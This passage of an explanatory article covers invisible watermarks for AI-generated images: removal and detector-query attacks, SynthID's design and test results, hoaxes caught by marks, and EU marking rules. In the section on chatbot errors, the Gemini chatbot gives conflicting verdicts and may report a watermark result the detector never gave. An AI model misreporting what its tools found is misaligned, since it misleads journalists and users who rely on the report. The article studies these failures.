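So no efficient attacker can do better than adding random noise about 1.4 times as large as the biggest change they are allowed to make. Lee and Chang tested this on 100 images with changes of size 30, roughly a quarter of the overall size of the starting noise. Random noise and an attack designed for this family of watermarks each removed 8% of the simplest marks.

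The guarantee rules out clever shortcuts, but if random noise of the permitted size would remove the mark, the attacker may be able to remove it too. The guarantee also covers only changes to the starting noise, while a real attacker edits the finished picture. Lee and Chang exclude attacks that exploit the backward run of the model from their proof. They did test one attack that regenerates the picture, and the watermark survived it.

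Access to a detector can help an attacker remove watermarks. An earlier defence used a single long-term secret to hide the detector's boundary, and its proof assumed that the attacker could not query a detector. Lee and Chang recovered that secret with about 268 million queries, in about 23 hours on five graphics processors. That is a lot of queries, and a company could slow the attack considerably by limiting queries per account. But an attacker would need to recover the secret only once, and could then remove later watermarks with little effort. Lee and Chang note that Google already lets the public query its SynthID detector and has announced an interface that lets software query it too.

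The paper's proof for its new scheme covers attackers who send all their queries in one batch, but not those who choose each query after seeing the answer to the last. The paper sketches how such an adaptive attacker could probably learn the new scheme's secret too, and leaves a defence to future work. The NeurIPS contestants never faced this scheme, which appeared two years later, but the leaderboard gave them limited adaptive access.

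## The case for watermarks as one layer of labelling

A capable attacker can probably remove most current watermarks, but most people who share AI images have no reason to try. Someone who posts an AI-generated birthday card, or passes on a striking picture without knowing where it came from, doesn't care whether it carries a hidden mark. If the mark survives cropping, compression and screenshots, a platform can label these images. Defenders of watermarks argue that these labels are worth having even if the mark would not survive an attack.

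This seems right for ordinary sharing, although there seem to be no good figures on how often people try to remove marks. The argument is weaker for hoaxes, because if the first person to share one strips the mark, every later copy will lack it. The watermark helps only if that person doesn't know about it or doesn't bother to remove it.

### What Google designed SynthID to withstand

The biggest test of this case is SynthID, which Google DeepMind launched in August 2023. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the image version, which marks finished pictures using a pair of neural networks, as StegaStamp does. Google preferred this to marking the starting noise, as Tree-Ring does, because the same system and detector then work with any generator. SynthID-O, a version for partner companies, can hide a 136-bit message in a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, and the message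 can record which company's generator made the picture.

The team planned for attackers who remove marks and for attackers who forge them, for example to pin an incriminating picture on someone else. They also considered attackers who try to steal the networks or the secret keys. What an attacker can do depends largely on access. Someone who can only submit pictures to a public service is much weaker than someone who has the detector, or who has the same picture with and without its mark. Google therefore keeps SynthID's networks private. It also makes each mark depend on its picture, so that copying the mark onto another picture is less likely to work.

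Gowal and colleagues write that "achieving perfect security is impossible". They aim to make the main attacks resource-intensive, and in particular to stop outsiders from removing marks on a large scale with few resources. This requires much less than the strong watermarking that Zhang and colleagues argued is impossible, so the impossibility theorem doesn't rule it out.

They tested SynthID-O on 10,000 photographs with 30 kinds of everyday edit, such as rotation, compression, added text and photo filters. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector found 99.98% of the marks when the strength of each edit varied at random, and 99.72% when every edit was at its most severe. In the severe test, the next-best system found about 83%. StegaStamp found about 67%, mainly because severe geometric changes, such as rotations, left only about 15% of its marks readable. StegaStamp had held up best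 against Zhao and colleagues' attack, so resisting one kind of attack evidently doesn't guarantee that a mark will survive everyday edits.

Google ran these tests on its own product, and they cover only everyday edits. Gowal and colleagues give no success rates for deliberate removal, though they did train SynthID to resist some weak, freely available models that redraw a picture. The contest's winners also redrew pictures, presumably with stronger models, so it is unclear how well SynthID would have resisted their attacks.

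Another problem is that Google can update its detector to counter a new attack, but it can't re-mark pictures already in circulation. By May 2026 it had marked more than 100 billion images and videos, up from about 10 billion pieces of content a year earlier, according to PPC Land, a news site about digital marketing. If someone finds an easy way to remove the current mark, all of those pictures could be vulnerable.

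### From Google's own mark to a shared one

OpenAI adopted SynthID in May 2026 and now adds it to its images alongside C2PA metadata (TNW, *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*, 2026). The invisible mark has also become more important to Google's own labelling, because since August 2026 Google has let users remove the visible mark from its AI content while the invisible one remains (Bonk, *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*, 2026).

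On October 7, 2026, Google opened a detector to the public. *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) describes it as a single place to check for content made with Google's or its partners' tools. It reads marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao, with Apple to follow, according to Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*. Before that, Gemini recognised only Google's marks, and OpenAI's checking site only OpenAI's. A fact-checker who picked the wrong tool would have got a negative result for an image with an intact SynthID mark.

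Google says people now make a million checks a day, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*. That is still few compared with the amount of marked content. By May 2026, people had used the check inside Gemini 50 million times, about once for every 2,000 images and videos Google had marked. Most viewers will therefore learn that a picture is AI-made only if a platform or browser checks it for them. Gowal and colleagues expect automatic checks eventually to cover most of the content shared on the web.

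Platforms can't use the public detector to check every upload, because users have to sign in, Google limits how many files each user can check a day, and the terms ban bulk checks by software. Platforms will need separate access for that, and Google has previewed an interface for software. The public detector's limits should also slow down query attacks like Lee and Chang's.

### A hoax that kept its mark

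In the summer of 2026, a picture spread on Reddit and X that appeared to show US senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed, covered in tubes and in great distress. People were already speculating about his health, because he had gone into hospital after an emergency call on June 14 and had hardly appeared in public since. In July, the fact-checking site Snopes found a SynthID mark in the picture and reported that it was AI-generated. TNW notes that the mark had survived screenshots as the picture moved between platforms.

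This is good evidence that a watermark can work outside the laboratory. It also shows that at least one person made a political hoax with a mainstream generator and left the mark readable. But eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026) reports that the picture had already spread widely when Snopes identified the mark, so the watermark helped to correct the hoax but did not prevent it.

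SynthID also helped in September 2026, when a picture circulated of the British home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, wearing a keffiyeh as a hijab. Full Fact's *AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online* (2026) used a SynthID mark to trace it to OpenAI's tools. But a handful of published successes can't show how often the method works, because fact-checkers have no SynthID finding to publish when a hoaxer strips the mark or uses a generator that never adds one.

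### Detector errors and chatbot errors

Until October 2026, most people who wanted to check for a Google watermark had to ask Gemini, Google's chatbot. *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* says Gemini looks for the watermark and also uses "its own reasoning" to write its reply. A wrong reply could therefore come from the detector or the chatbot.

The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026) describes a case from January 2026. The White House had posted a photograph in which the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong appeared to be sobbing during her arrest. Less than an hour earlier, the homeland security secretary had posted the same scene, with Levy Armstrong looking composed. Reporters asked Gemini three times whether the White House version carried a SynthID mark:

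- The first time, Gemini replied that SynthID results showed that Google's AI had probably generated or altered the picture. The Intercept published a story on that basis.
- The second time, Gemini called the picture authentic and didn't mention SynthID.
- The third time, it replied that, according to SynthID, the picture was not made with Google's AI.

The second reply looks like a chatbot error, because Gemini described Levy Armstrong as stoic and so had apparently confused the two versions. The conflict between the first and third replies is harder to explain. The detector may have raised a false alarm the first time or missed a real mark the third time, or Gemini may have reported a result the detector never gave. The reporters had no easy way to query the detector directly. Google said its staff could not reproduce the first result, and it never explained the discrepancy. The White House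 did not dispute that someone had doctored the picture, so even a correct "not made with Google AI" could have misled a reader who took it to mean "real".

A clearer case of chatbot error came in July. In *Warning*, an article for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, Schenk describes uploading real and AI-generated files one after another in the same Gemini chat. In all four test chats, Gemini repeated its verdict on the first file when he asked about the second. A real photograph was therefore reported as watermarked if it followed an AI image, and an AI image as unmarked if it followed a real photograph. Schenk suspected a fault in the link between the chatbot and the detector, which fits the pattern well. Google told Lead Stories on July 16 that it had released a fix worldwide, and the site's own tests appeared to confirm it. The bug doesn't obviously explain The Intercept's experience,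 where the verdict on the same picture changed.

The public detector avoids this kind of confusion because it reports only "watermark detected" or "watermark not detected". But two weeks after it opened, Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's detector had flagged five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them denied it. Some of the posters could have been wrong, since a colleague may retouch a photograph with an AI tool without mentioning it. However, Google updated the detector after the investigation, which suggests that at least some of the flags were errors by the detector.

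Five false alarms aren't surprising at a million checks a day, since even a false positive rate of 0.1% could produce up to 1,000 a day. The real rate could be much lower. The portal's help page describes false alarms as very rare, but Rijo found no accuracy figures in its documentation. Without those figures, a journalist can't tell how much to trust a positive result when it contradicts a politician's account of a photograph.

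### Why a negative result proves little

The most serious objection to relying on watermarks is that some generators don't add them, and even a better detector can't find a mark that isn't there. TNW gives open-source models and companies outside the programme as examples. Google warns users that its portal is "not a general AI detector" and that a negative result does not rule out AI.

The share of deceptive AI images that a detector catches is roughly

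$$\text{share caught}=c\,(1-r)\,t$$

where $c$ is the share that came from a generator whose marks the detector can read, $r$ is the share of those whose marks someone has removed, and $t$ is the true positive rate on the rest. Suppose that half of deceptive images come from such generators, that hoaxers remove one mark in five, and that the detector finds practically all the others. It then catches 40% of the deceptive images. A watermark that nobody could remove would raise this to 50%. Persuading more companies to add marks, so that $c$ rose from 50% to 80%, would raise it to 64% with no improvement in the watermark at all.

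These numbers are only illustrative, and $c$ and $r$ are not independent. If marks became harder to remove, some hoaxers would switch to generators that don't add them.

The same example shows why a fact-checker should treat the two results differently. Suppose that half of the suspicious pictures that reach her are AI-made, that 40% of those have a readable mark, and that the false positive rate is 0.1%. If the detector finds a mark, the chance that the picture is AI-made rises from 50% to about 99.8%, which gives her strong evidence. If it finds none, the chance falls only to about 38%, so she should keep investigating.

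Gowal and colleagues accept much of this. They write that SynthID alone will not solve misinformation or impersonation, and that it has to work alongside C2PA metadata and other tools that all the major companies adopt. One such tool is a database of fingerprints of the pictures a company has generated. Forgery would be harder if a suspicious picture had to both carry the watermark and match a stored fingerprint.

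### The EU makes marking compulsory

Unlike the voluntary US commitments, the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable form, so that others can detect it as artificial. The European Commission's summary of Article 50(2) says the technical methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust, and reliable as far as technically feasible". Providers may take into account the cost, the limits of each type of content and the generally acknowledged state of the art.

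The law requires only what is "technically feasible", so it presumably does not require a watermark that withstands every attack if no company can build one. A provider would find it harder to defend a watermark that was clearly weaker than those its competitors already used.

The obligation took effect on August 2, 2026. Systems already on the market had until December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's page *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The page introduces a voluntary code, which was published on June 10, 2026. Independent experts drafted the code to help companies comply. Signing it adds no legal duties but gives companies a recognised way to show that they meet the existing ones.

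The Code treats watermarks as one layer among several. The law firm PLMJ lists digitally signed, time-stamped metadata and an invisible watermark that is "difficult to remove". Fingerprints and logs of what a system has generated can supplement these marks but are not enough on their own. This combination is close to what NIST suggested in 2024 and to what OpenAI already does with C2PA and SynthID.

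It is less clear how secure the watermark has to be. Article 50(2) requires only "robust" methods, which in NIST's terms need not withstand deliberate attack. The phrase "difficult to remove" suggests that deliberate removal counts too. However, the Commission's explanation of the Code does not specify what removal rate would count as failure or which attacks a mark must survive. A watermark could pass a demanding test of cropping and compression, as SynthID-O did, and still fail against a team like the contest's winners. The regulator's choice of test would then determine whether such a mark counted as "robust".

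The Code also requires signatories to forbid users, in their terms of use, from deliberately stripping metadata from AI-generated content, according to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. Signatories' own systems must also keep any existing metadata marks, where feasible, when they turn one picture into another. The second rule could do more good because it prevents accidental losses, whereas a ban in the terms of use is unlikely to stop someone who is making a hoax.

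The second draft of the Code required a watermark that the public could read, but the final version makes this one of several options for interoperability, according to the law firm Freshfields. Companies are therefore freer to keep their detectors private, which makes attacks harder but leaves fact-checkers more dependent on each company's cooperation.

By November 18, 2026, 266 organisations had signed at least one of the Code's two sections, and 103 had signed the section on marking and detection (European Commission, 2026). The signatories to that section include Google, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic, Mistral and Black Forest Labs. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged the Code adequate.

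These signatures should improve coverage among mainstream services, but they do less about models that people download and run themselves, such as some of Black Forest Labs' image models. Building the watermark into the model would make it harder for users to switch off, but PLMJ describes that as a recommendation, and Freshfields notes that the final Code softened the requirements for model-level marking.
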